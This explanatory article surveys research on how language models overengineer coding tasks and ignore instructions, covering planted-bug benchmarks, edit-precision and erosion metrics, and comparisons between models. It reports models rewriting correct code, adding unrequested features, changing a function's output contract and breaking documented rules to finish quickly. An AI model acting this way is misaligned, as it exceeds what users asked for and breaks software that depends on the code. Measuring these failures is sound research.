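# Overengineering and instruction-following failures of large language models on coding tasks

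## What counts as overengineering, and what counts as not following an instruction?

Developers usually test the code that a large language model writes, but code that passes the tests can still be a poor answer to the request. The model may have added code, files or actions that nobody asked for, which programmers call overengineering. Or it may have failed to follow an instruction by ignoring a condition stated in the request, such as a ban on outside libraries.

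Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took a working Python function from a public set of programming tasks and planted an off-by-one error, which puts a boundary one step away from where it belongs. The smallest repair changes one line. GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both versions pass the same five tests, and the one-line repair restores the original function, so the task didn't need the other changes. The size of the repair also depended on the model. The researchers gave the identical input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 for one model to 60 for another.

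A code model is a language model used to write or edit code. A patch is the set of lines that a change adds to and removes from existing code. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Pass@1 is the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests, so the one-line patch and the 60-line patch score the same.

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to read files, edit them and execute commands. The harness is the software around the model that supplies these tools, standing instructions and permission rules. An agent can overdo a job in ways that a model giving a single written answer cannot, because it can also delete a file or change a setting.

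### The forms of overengineering

Overengineering means adding structure, generality, checks or features that the task neither states nor needs. An import that a new function depends on, for example, is not overengineering even if the request doesn't mention it. Over-editing is a narrower form of overengineering that involves changing more of the existing code than a correct fix requires. It is the easiest form to measure because a bug often has a known, small fix to compare against.

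Unrequested features are the clearest case of overengineering. In one repair that Zhu, Lim and Kan collected, DeepSeek V3.2 had to correct a sample count and an index in a plotting function. It built a more elaborate plot, with scatter points, an analytic curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid.

Speculative abstraction is harder for a non-programmer to recognize. An abstraction, such as a helper function, class or configuration option, replaces a particular piece of code with a general one that several uses can share. It is speculative when only one use exists and the others are guesses. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, has sample wording against speculative abstractions and against needless features, comments and checks.

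Extra checks can seem harmless but introduce errors. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a bug in a program that decodes binary messages into position records. The correct fix is a single guard that checks that at least two bytes remain before the program reads a two-byte status value. The model added six guards across four read operations, and three of the guards protect bytes that every valid message contains. A guard around the code that reads the device's time also introduced a new error. When only two or three bytes are left, the program skips the time without consuming those bytes, then reads them as the status and produces a wrong record. The test suite still passes because no test covers a message with that little data left.

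The rest is needless files and comments. These include comments that restate obvious code, documentation for functions unrelated to the task, and stray scripts. Anthropic observes that its models sometimes create temporary files as a scratchpad and that this can improve the result, so such files are excess mainly when the model leaves them behind.

A patch's length alone is an unreliable sign of overengineering or of failure to follow an instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at agents' patches that solved real issues in Python projects but were longer than the human fix, and had two language models label the reasons. The most common labels were wordy implementation, on around 60% of the longer patches, and scope creep, meaning changes beyond what the fix needed, on 50 to 65%. Needless defensive code and excessive documentation each came to roughly 20 to 30%.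 Wordiness is poor style, but it does the same job in more lines without adding anything the task did not need. Only about 10% of the patches were labelled "overengineered", which Wang and colleagues reserve for needless architecture, but most scope creep and needless defensive code also count as overengineering in the broader sense. These shares are rough, because the researchers told the labelling models to treat the human patch as minimal and optimal, which it is not always, and removed all newly added files beforehand, so stray scripts were not counted.

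### "You aren't gonna need it"

Programmers warned one another about overengineering long before language models wrote code. The best-known warning, "you aren't going to need it", comes from Extreme Programming, a method that has teams build software in short rounds and reshape it as they learn. Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, traces the phrase to a project called C3, where Kent Beck said it each time Chet Hendrickson brought him a capability that the system would soon need.

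Some early discussion of the rule took place on C2 Wiki, a website that programmers edited together. Its page *You Arent Gonna Need It* advises programmers to implement things when they need them, "never when you just foresee that you need them". There, Ron Jeffries, one of the method's advocates, answers an imaginary colleague who wants to add a function early to save time. He argues that early work saves time only if the same work would take longer later, and that the team already has too much to do today. He adds that there is a high chance that nobody will need the function, or that someone will have to rewrite it once the real need is clear.

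Beck said the rule is "not the same as forgetting experience, acting stupid, or abandoning morals". In his example, a developer writing a function that decides whether a year is a leap year should write tests for the awkward kinds of leap year they know about, and the job is unfinished until those tests pass. By this standard, a defensive check is part of the job if it guards against a case that can occur within the task, which rules out a check on a byte that every valid message contains.

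Fowler extends the rule from features to abstractions that exist only for future flexibility, but he applies it only when someone adds complexity now for a later benefit. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour) is allowed, because the rule works only if code stays easy to change.

A model that tidies a whole function while fixing one line may follow the old rule, "you aren't gonna need it," and still draw the newer complaint about code models, because it hands over far more than the user wanted to review. It has exceeded the scope of the request, which is the set of changes and actions that the request states or reasonably implies. An out-of-scope action is a step an agent takes that the request does not cover, such as deleting a file.

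### Stated and unstated constraints

Instruction adherence is the degree to which code satisfies the constraints stated in the request, regardless of whether it works. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that fix the same bug and pass the tests, but differ in whether they preserved the interface that other programs call, reproduced the bug before patching it, tested that the bug would not return, and reported the commands they ran.

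*Harness-IF* (2026) defines a constraint as one specific rule, narrow enough that a judge can mark it pass, fail or not applicable from the record of a run. The constraints in *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) include words that must or must not appear, limits on the number of lines, restrictions on creating or deleting files, and rules about the order of work. One sentence can contain several constraints, and an agent can obey some while breaking others. In an example from Zhu, Lei and colleagues, the agent must change files in one folder only, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting completion.

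An explicit constraint can also come from a project file or the harness's standing instructions. A rule about naming branches (parallel versions of a project) binds the agent just as much there as in the user's message. *ContextCov* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which agents break such rules. In omission, the relevant rule has no effect on what the model generates. In override, the model breaks the documented rule to match the surrounding code or to finish quickly. The distinction is plausible, but the scenarios behind it came from informal conversations with an agent about a single project's instruction file, so they do not establish how common either failure is.

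A coding request can carry implied constraints as well as explicit ones such as "use no external library." A developer who asks another to fix a line usually doesn't add "change nothing else," because it seems too obvious to say. Models often miss these implied constraints. Wang and colleagues describe a spiral in which an agent starts work without inferring them, the user rejects the result and adds further requests, and new misunderstandings follow.

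The instructions that Zhu, Lim and Kan gave their models show the boundary between overengineering and not following an instruction. Every version forbade changes to the function's signature (its name and inputs), its default values and its docstring (the short description at the top). The plain version then ended "Fix and complete my function." Another version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible", which made an implied constraint explicit. Under the plain wording, a model that rewrites the body but leaves the protected parts alone has broken no stated rule. The word "complete" could even be read as inviting additions, though the function was complete apart from the planted bug.

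Implied constraints are also easier to dispute than explicit ones. Two sensible developers can disagree about whether an extra input check is welcome, but not about whether a file contains a particular import. Researchers who study overengineering therefore generally need a baseline, such as a known minimal fix or a human's patch, but they can often check adherence to an explicit rule without one.

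### Four combinations

Because the two failures are separate, a model can commit either, both or neither. Take a two-line function:

```python
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

Suppose a user tells a model, "This crashes when the list is empty. Make it return 0 in that case. Do not import anything." The model could answer in four broad ways.

| | Restrained | Excessive |
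|---|---|---|
| **Obedient** | Adds one line before the return: `if not prices: return 0`. | Adds that line, then a type check on every price, an optional rounding setting, a `median` function and a long docstring. Imports nothing. |
| **Disobedient** | Imports `mean` from Python's own `statistics` module and returns `mean(prices) if prices else 0`. | Imports the numpy library, wraps the calculation in a `PriceStatistics` class with a configurable default, and writes a separate usage guide. |

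All four answers return 0 for an empty list and the right average for an ordinary one, so a test suite that checks only those two things passes them all. A script that searches for import lines would catch both answers that disobey the instruction, but it would miss the type checks, the rounding setting and the median. A line count could flag those additions, but it would miss the short answer that imports `mean` even though the user ruled out imports.

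An excessive answer that meets every stated constraint is likely to be the hardest kind for a user to complain about. GPT-5.4's 60-line repair shows how easily this can happen. The plain instructions ruled out changes only to the function's signature, default values and docstring, and input validation can be added to the function's body without changing any of these.

In the other corner of the table, the same file can include things nobody asked for and omit things that were required. *RealBench* (2026), which tests models on generating whole software projects, reports generated code that has unnecessary features but lacks important required functions. This example fits the table only loosely, because a missing function is a failure to complete the task as well as a failure to follow instructions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a long answer is thorough.

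Whether an answer counts as overengineering or as a failure to follow instructions also depends on how the user words the request. If the user had added "change nothing else", the same answer with the median function would have broken an instruction. Much of what users experience as a model doing too much would count as a broken instruction if they had written the instruction down. Some benchmarks do include such instructions. In *ANCHOR*, 518 of the 2,836 individual constraints concern where, how much or in what way the agent may change the code.

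Overengineering and not following an instruction are different from writing wrong code and from hard-coding answers to tests. Wrong code gives an incorrect result on some input that the task covers, whereas code that is overengineered or doesn't follow an instruction may be correct on every such input. Hard-coding means writing the values that the tests expect instead of the logic that would produce them. The resulting code is less general than the task requires, while overengineered code is often more general than it needs to be.

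## How is unnecessary change measured in a bug fix?

To measure unnecessary change, researchers have to compare the model's fix with one known to be as small as possible, because tests and patch length can't show which changes were needed. Real bugs rarely come with such a fix, since even programmers' patches aren't always minimal.

### Measuring without a known fix

Cassano, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can It Edit?*, tried to find surplus code with tests alone. Their benchmark, CanItEdit, has 105 Python editing problems that eight programmers wrote by hand, a third of them bug fixes. The tests for each problem run every line of the programmers' solution. If a model's answer passes but contains lines that no test runs, the task probably didn't need those lines. The metric, ExcessCode, is the number of lines the tests never run divided by the number of lines the model changed, averaged over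 the passing answers.

ExcessCode doesn't count unnecessary code that the tests run. Suppose a model fixes the two-line function that averages a list of prices, and also adds a line that checks whether `prices` is a list and a line that raises an error if it isn't. Every test runs the check, but none triggers the error, so ExcessCode counts only the line that raises it. A needless rounding step would run in every test, so ExcessCode wouldn't count it, and the step would even lower the score by adding to the number of changed lines.

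GPT-4's ExcessCode score was 0.05 on bug fixes, compared with 0.31 on tasks that asked for new behaviour. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.00 on bug fixes. The models of that time may have made only small changes when fixing bugs, or they may have rewritten code that the tests then ran, and ExcessCode can't distinguish the two. Cassano and colleagues describe the metric as a fraction of the changed lines, but some published values exceed 1, reaching 2.79, so the scores allow rough comparison at most. Two years later, *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) still used the metric and reported 0.31 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the detailed version of the instructions, where GPT-4 had scored 0.15. Both figures have a margin of 0.09, which is too wide to rank the two models with confidence.

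Tests could also expose needless changes by failing when a model breaks something outside the requested edit. To check how often that would happen, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, searched more than 150 code benchmarks for ones that pair existing code with human-written editing instructions and tests. They found two, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *EDIT-Bench* from requests that developers had made in their daily work. It has 108 core problems, expanded to 540 by translation into other languages. Its median problem has four tests, compared with 13 in CanItEdit, and its tests run a median of only 40% of the file.

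The auditors then looked at the 39 EDIT-Bench problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. They used a language model to label these test suites and concluded that 59% would miss changes outside the requested edit. This means that in about 23 of the 91 problems they could run, a model could damage neighbouring code and still pass every test.

Better tests would catch more of this damage, but no test suite can detect that a model needlessly rewrote a loop if the results are identical. Detecting that requires comparing the model's fix with a known one.

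### Planting a bug with a known fix

Zhu and colleagues break working programs so that the correct fix is known in advance. They took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A script parses each solution into a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure, and applies one or two faults from a fixed list. It may turn `<` into `<=`, shift a list index by one, swap a plus for a minus, replace a mean with a median, or remove a check for empty input. If the altered program still passes its tests, the researchers discard it. Otherwise it becomes a repair task, and the reference fix reverses the planted faults.

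Of the 400 tasks, 232 contain one fault and 168 contain two. The functions are short, averaging about ten executable lines, with a maximum of 34. Half of the reference fixes change a single token, such as a name, number, operator or bracket. Another 42% change two tokens, and no fix touches more than two lines. The researchers used scripted faults rather than bugs written by a language model because a script keeps each fault small and of a known type.

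The test filter checks only that the broken program fails as a whole, so in a task with two faults, one may be harmless. In one task that Zhu and colleagues describe, the second fault is a sorting argument that has no effect. A model that leaves the argument alone can pass with a smaller edit than the reference fix. This error favours the model, so it can't make a small repair look excessive.

### Excess edit distance

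Three versions of each function enter the calculation: the faulty code C, the reference fix G and the model's output M. The edit distance between two versions is the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the token count of the longer version gives d, which always lies between 0 and 1. The score is then:

```
D_gold  = d(G, C)
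D_model = d(M, C)
excess  = D_model − D_gold
```

D_gold is the size of the reference fix, which is the smallest known repair, and D_model is the size of the model's repair, both measured from the same faulty code. An excess of zero means the model changed as much as the reference fix, and a positive excess means it changed more.

Suppose the faulty function C has 40 tokens, and the reference fix G replaces one of them. Repair A replaces three tokens without changing the length. Repair B is 100 tokens long and is 70 edits away from C.

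| | Tokens | Edits from C | Distance from C | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fix G | 40 | 1 | 1/40 = 0.025 | 0 |
| Repair A | 40 | 3 | 3/40 = 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Repair B | 100 | 70 | 70/100 = 0.70 | 0.675 |

Repair B has to insert at least 60 tokens to reach its length, and the remaining edits rework the original code. Because the number of edits is divided by the length of the longer version, the distance rises more slowly as repairs become very large. If B were 400 tokens long and required 370 edits, it would have more than five times as many edits, but its distance would rise only from 0.70 to 0.925.

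The researchers strip out comments and formatting before comparing code, so needless comments don't worsen a model's score. They count tokens instead of characters, so a long variable name counts the same as a short one. The formula also ignores where the changes are, so a model that fixes the bug in a different way, but with the same number of edits relative to length, has an excess of zero.

Zhu and colleagues compared token distance with CodeBLEU, an established score that rewards long stretches of matching code. In two test cases, o4-mini fixed the faults and renamed some nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrites as smaller changes because each renamed variable interrupts a stretch of matching code. Token distance scored o4-mini's changes as smaller.

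A short patch can still make a function harder to follow, so the second measure is added cognitive complexity. This is the complexity of the model's output minus that of the reference fix, scored by a rule that G. Ann Campbell wrote for the software company SonarSource. Roughly, the rule adds one point for each branch or loop, plus one for each branch or loop that encloses it. A loop with one `if` inside it therefore scores three points, one for the loop and two for the nested `if`. Renaming a variable adds no points. The measure compares the output with G instead of C because some of the planted faults remove a check, and restoring it shouldn't count against the model.

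Both averages cover only passing repairs, because otherwise a model that returned the faulty code untouched would appear to be good at avoiding unnecessary changes. The drawback is that each model's average covers a somewhat different set of tasks.

### How much do models change by default?

Zhu and colleagues tested 50 settings, each a model with reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering) either on or off. Each setting had one attempt at each task with the plain wording, which doesn't ask the model to keep the original code. On average the models passed 81% of the tasks with an excess of 0.195. Asking them to keep the original code lowered the excess. The table gives the results with the plain wording for a selection of the models, all with reasoning on.

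| Model | Developer | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.912 | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.912 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 0.875 | 0.100 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.50 |
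| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 0.850 | 0.149 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 0.763 | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.823 | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.723 | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.713 | 0.438 | 3.83 |

The first and last rows show the lowest and highest excess among all 50 settings. The median function in the benchmark has 102 tokens. If a model fixes one token in a function of that length and otherwise only inserts code, an excess of 0.06 means about seven surplus tokens and an excess of 0.44 means about 80, which nearly doubles the function's length.

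The pass rate is a poor predictor of how much a model rewrites. With reasoning off, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek Chat V3.1 both passed 80.2% of the tasks, but their excess was 0.132 and 0.235 respectively. Nothing in the table suggests that larger edits are more reliable either. The two Claude models passed most often and made the smallest edits, while GPT-5 passed least often and made the largest. This may be because each added line is another chance to break something, but the experiment doesn't test this.

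Comparing Qwen 3.6 Plus with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shows why a second measure is useful. Their excess edit distance is the same to three decimal places, but Gemini's repairs add ten times as much cognitive complexity. Qwen's extra changes must be mostly code without new branches.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since this test, so the ranking describes the models of early 2026. The spread between models is the more durable result. Given the same tasks and prompt, the models differed by a factor of seven in how much excess change they made, so the tasks themselves don't force a model to make large repairs.

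Models rewrite more code when fixing some faults than others. The researchers made five broken variants of each of the 400 functions and collected 10,000 repairs from five models. The largest excess, 0.353, came from faults in slice bounds, the two numbers in an expression like `x[a:b]` that select part of a list. Slice faults also had the highest pass rate of the six fault types the researchers highlight, 0.874, so difficulty can't explain the amount of rewriting. List indexing had the next largest excess at 0.244, followed by sort order at 0.239. Inverted conditions had a lower excess, 0.207, but the highest added complexity, 1.46.

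Zhu and colleagues suggest that such faults are ambiguous. An off-by-one index can look like a sign that the whole function handles its input carelessly, so the model treats the surrounding code as possibly faulty too. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it, for example by telling the models that the rest of the function was correct. The slice result may also rest on few functions, since only three of the 400 tasks in the main benchmark contain a slice fault, compared with 48 for comparison operators, which have an excess of 0.210.

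### What does the surplus consist of?

Of the 10,000 repairs, 8,195 passed their tests. About a third of these were no larger than the reference fix, while 530 had an excess of 0.5 or more. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the 530 into types, and one repair can belong to several types.

| Type | Share of the 530 | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Adds broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
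| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solves the task afresh instead of patching the code |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changes the function's output, its side effects or the data passed to it |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Adds extras such as plots and reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Adds backup resources or hard-coded data |

One GPT-5.5 repair illustrates defensive generalisation. The function wrongly rejected strings of numbers, and one condition needed correcting. GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing, separate handling for strings, lists and single values, a check for infinite numbers, and new labels on a plot. DeepSeek V3.2 produced a data-flow rewrite when it had to correct a check for empty input in a function that counts fruit. It replaced the short counting code with its own dictionaries and loops.

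Contract drift is the type most likely to do harm. In one example, a function recorded measurements of processor use and wrote each one to a file as a separate line. GPT-5.5 fixed the planted faults, but it also changed the function to write all the measurements at the end as a single list. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line during the recording would stop working.

GPT-5.5 both devised the categories and applied them, so the researchers ran several checks. It had also written 213 of the 530 repairs. When those are excluded, defensive generalisation falls to 53.0% and data-flow rewriting rises to 69.7%, making data-flow rewriting the more common of the two. The drop implies that about 81% of GPT-5.5's own bulky repairs showed defensive generalisation, a higher rate than for the other four models combined. When five models from different developers labelled the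 same 500 repairs, they agreed closely on feature accretion, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.40 on contract drift, so the 34.7% reported for it is a rough figure.

GPT-5.5 also labelled the rest of the passing repairs, and 98.3% of those no larger than the reference fix received no label. The two most common types were defensive generalisation and data-flow rewriting. Slightly oversized repairs are more likely to contain an added check than a new solution: defensive generalisation appears in 14% of repairs with an excess between 0 and 0.1 and in 34% of those between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 2% and 11% for data-flow rewriting. Data-flow rewriting becomes more common as repairs get bigger, and appears in about two thirds of the most oversized ones.

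### Do developers agree with the scores?

Zhu and colleagues showed 100 pairs of repairs to three programmers with five to ten years of experience. Both repairs in a pair fixed the same program and passed its tests. The programmers did not know which model wrote each repair or how the metrics scored it. For each pair, they chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. Excluding ties, the majority chose the repair with the lower excess edit distance in 94.8% of pairs for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. Added cognitive complexity matched the majority's choice less often, at 72.7% and 69.2%, so it works better as a supplement than as a measure on its own.

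The judges were volunteers from outside the research group who knew the researchers personally. Their choices show that the score ranks repairs much as programmers would, but not that the larger repair in a pair contained anything unnecessary, because a valid fix can be long.

In a separate audit, one annotator examined 100 passing repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79. Another 17 were legitimate fixes that took a different route from the reference, and four were unclear. Of the 96 clear cases, 82.3% had unnecessary edits (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%). About one high score in six is therefore a false alarm, which matters more for judging a single repair than for comparing models, unless some models choose alternative routes much more often than others. The audit covered only high scores, so it doesn't show how many small repairs contain a needless check that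 barely raises the score.

The bigger doubt is whether the results hold beyond the benchmark. The planted faults are artificial, and real bugs often involve a missing case or a misunderstanding that can't be fixed by changing a single token. The functions are also short, self-contained and all in Python. A programmer may rewrite ten lines without much thought but hesitate to rewrite 500 that other people's code depends on, and a model may also behave differently with code like that. The prompt also gives the model a full specification of the function alongside the faulty code, which makes it easy to rewrite the function from scratch. A bug report in a real project may describe only the symptom.

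### Counting the lines that mattered

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently developed a similar test and applied it to longer programs. They had language models write the bugs and kept only those that made the program's tests fail. Their first set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each. The second has 484 programs with bugs that can span several lines, and 228 of these programs come from real software projects, in files of 110 to 1,222 lines.

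The benchmark reports a model's edit precision, which is the share of its edited lines that were needed to fix the bugs, and its bug recall, which is the share of all the bugs that it fixed. Suppose a program has two one-line bugs, and a model fixes both but also edits eight other lines. Its precision is 2/10, or 0.2, and its recall is 2/2, or 1.

To decide whether the model fixed a particular bug, the researchers take the program with every other bug correctly repaired, insert the model's edits for that bug, and run the tests. If the tests pass, the bug counts as fixed. The software then searches for the smallest part of those edits that still passes, and only the lines in that part count as needed. A fix can have up to two more needed lines than the reference without penalty in the first set, and one more in the second. This tolerance avoids penalizing some alternative fixes that excess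 edit distance would flag.

Bug recall, unlike a pass rate, also gives a model credit for fixing only some of the bugs. A model that fixes three of four bugs fails the tests, just like a model that fixes none, but its recall is 0.75. However, recall can be too low when the model rewrites much of the program. Among passing answers with imperfect recall, 70% were correct programs that the model had restructured so much that the software could not match its edits to individual bugs.

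The prompt for the main results asked for minimal edits. Without that request, precision was lower for every model tested. Even with it, no model exceeded 72% precision on the single-line bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 71.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.4%. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on passed the tests on 79.0% of programs, the most of the nine models, but its precision was only 45.0%. GPT-5.1-Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, passed 76.1% with a precision of 39.7%. These figures are somewhat low because Chai and colleagues had first removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly.

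On the longer and more varied set, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both reached 77.8% precision, and GPT-5.5 reached 60.9%. However, GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than Claude Opus 4.7, 84.3% against 75.8%. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 made much smaller repairs than GPT-5.5 and also passed more tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 made less unnecessary change than GPT-5.5 on both benchmarks but passed more tasks on only one, which is good evidence that avoiding unnecessary change is separate from correctness. The two results are not fully independent, since both benchmarks draw on BigCodeBench.

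In longer programs, the reference fix is also less certain to be the shortest, since a bug of several lines might be fixed by changing fewer. Chai and colleagues checked this for the smaller programs by trying every partial repair and discarding the bug if one passed the tests. For the project files, where a bug can cover 30 lines, they could try only single-line repairs. A model that found a shorter fix there might score lower on precision, although its fix would still pass.

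Models' memory of published solutions from their training data explains little of the rewriting. Chai and colleagues tested this on 500 programs by having a model reword the reference solutions before planting the bugs. Precision rose only from 73.0% to about 76%, and it should have changed much more if memory were the main cause.

They inspected repairs that fixed every bug but changed too much, and found that 66.8% of the surplus edits altered code that was already correct. Only 9.8% added redundant checks, compared with 64.2% for defensive generalisation in the other study. The two figures are compatible because Zhu and colleagues labelled only the bulkiest repairs, allowed several labels for each, and had not asked for small changes. Programmers with more than five years of Python experience also rated how targeted repairs were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings tracked precision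 fairly closely (rank correlation 0.72).

Chai and colleagues also gave models up to three attempts at 500 of the programs, and in one version the models could see the tests and error messages. The extra attempts raised the pass rate and the number of bugs fixed, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. They conclude that the models responded to a failed test by rewriting more of the program instead of using the failure to locate the bug. Part of the effect could have a simpler cause, since a second attempt that builds on a failed first one may keep its needless changes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best precision of the systems that could see test results, at only about 50%.

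## How much superfluous code do agents leave in whole projects?

Excess edit distance and edit precision both require a fix known to be close to minimal. Nobody has such a reference for a whole program, because two programmers who build a tool from the same description may divide it into different files and functions, and neither version is the standard for the other. A change to a large project has the same problem, since the developers' patch is only one of many that would work.

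Researchers have therefore looked for surplus code by scanning programs for known patterns of waste, deleting parts of an agent's patch to see whether the tests still pass, or having a language model compare the patch with the one a developer wrote.

### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents build on their own earlier code. It has 36 hand-written problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, the agent receives a specification and writes a program from scratch. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and its program from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation.

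In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. The next four checkpoints add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and support for three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The specifications describe only inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests.

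An agent solves a checkpoint only if its program passes the new tests and all those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5's figure rises to 28.1% without the tests from earlier checkpoints, and to 66.8% when counting only the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. Most of its programs therefore did the main job but failed on less obvious cases.

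The researchers measure code quality separately from correctness, with two scores that run from 0 to 1:

```
verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

mass(f)   = complexity(f) × √(lines in f)
erosion   = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

A list of 137 rules defines the wasteful patterns, and a line that breaks several rules counts once. Complexity here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly its number of branching points plus one. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and two functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. Their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so the erosion is 160/200, or 0.8. Splitting the large function into four parts with a complexity of about 5 each lowers the erosion to 0, although the program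 behaves as before.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, a command-line resource manager, shows how erosion builds up. Its `main` function started at 38 lines and used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint it had 240 lines, and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the library call with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options has two branches, one for the form `--role admin` and one for the form `--role=admin`. All seven pairs follow the same template, which the agent never moved into a shared function.

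Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Almost all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. As the programs grew longer, their pass rate on error-handling tests fell from 80.1% to 62.2%, though the later tests may be harder.

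The table gives results for some of the models, with the average for a set of human-maintained projects in the last row.

| Author of the code | Checkpoints solved | Core tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
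| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

This ranking nearly reverses the one for bug fixes. When Zhu and colleagues planted small faults, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 made the smallest repairs, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rewrote far more. On this benchmark, the two GPT models' code has the lowest erosion and verbosity, and the two Claude models' code is among the most eroded. The benchmark ran the GPT models in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code, so the harnesses may account for part of the difference.

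A plausible reason for the reversal is that adding a branch to an existing function is usually a smaller edit than reorganising it, so an agent that always makes the smallest edit will tend to produce the large functions that count towards erosion. Fowler's defence of "you aren't gonna need it" depends on programmers reorganising code as they go, and an agent that leaves out unneeded code but never reorganises could produce something like the 240-line `main`. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same models, in the same harness, on both kinds of task.

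It is also unclear how much the erosion score matters in practice. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicts the pass rate and cost at the next. Its correlation with the pass rate was −0.018, effectively zero, and with cost it was 0.167. The number of lines in the program predicted both better, at −0.212 and 0.502. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length made little difference. These figures don't show that an agent finds an eroded program harder to extend, though a reader may well find it harder to follow.

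### Are human projects really cleaner?

To compare the agents' code with human code, Orlanski and colleagues collected 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to major frameworks, and sampled up to 30 saved versions from each one's history. On average, the agents' programs were 2.3 times as verbose as the projects' latest versions and had twice the erosion. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program.

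Maturity explains little of the gap between the agents' programs, which are small and new, and the human projects, many of which are large and mature. Human projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, while those with at least 10,000 stars averaged 0.19 and 0.37. Size could matter more, because one oversized function makes up a larger share of a small program. Human solutions to the 36 problems would settle the matter better than existing projects can, but the comparison includes none.

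The 137 rules may also favour the human projects. The researchers based them partly on wasteful code they had seen in agents' output, as well as on complaints on social media and good practice. Human programmers may have wasteful habits that no rule covers.

The evidence on how fast code gets worse is weaker than the evidence on how verbose or eroded it is. The verbosity of the agents' code grew by 0.0144 per checkpoint and its erosion by 0.0264, compared with medians of 0.0022 and 0.0053 per sampled version in the human projects. But a checkpoint is a large change to a small program. Even late in a problem, the average checkpoint changed lines equal to 29.5% of the program, and few updates to an established framework come near that. Agents and humans differed less in how often their code got worse than in how fast. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of agent runs and over the sampled history of 68%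 of human projects, while erosion rose in 77% and 53%.

Human projects may now contain agent-written code, which would narrow the gap. The effect looks small so far. In 321 projects with enough history before and after January 2024, median verbosity rose by 0.002 and erosion by 0.014.

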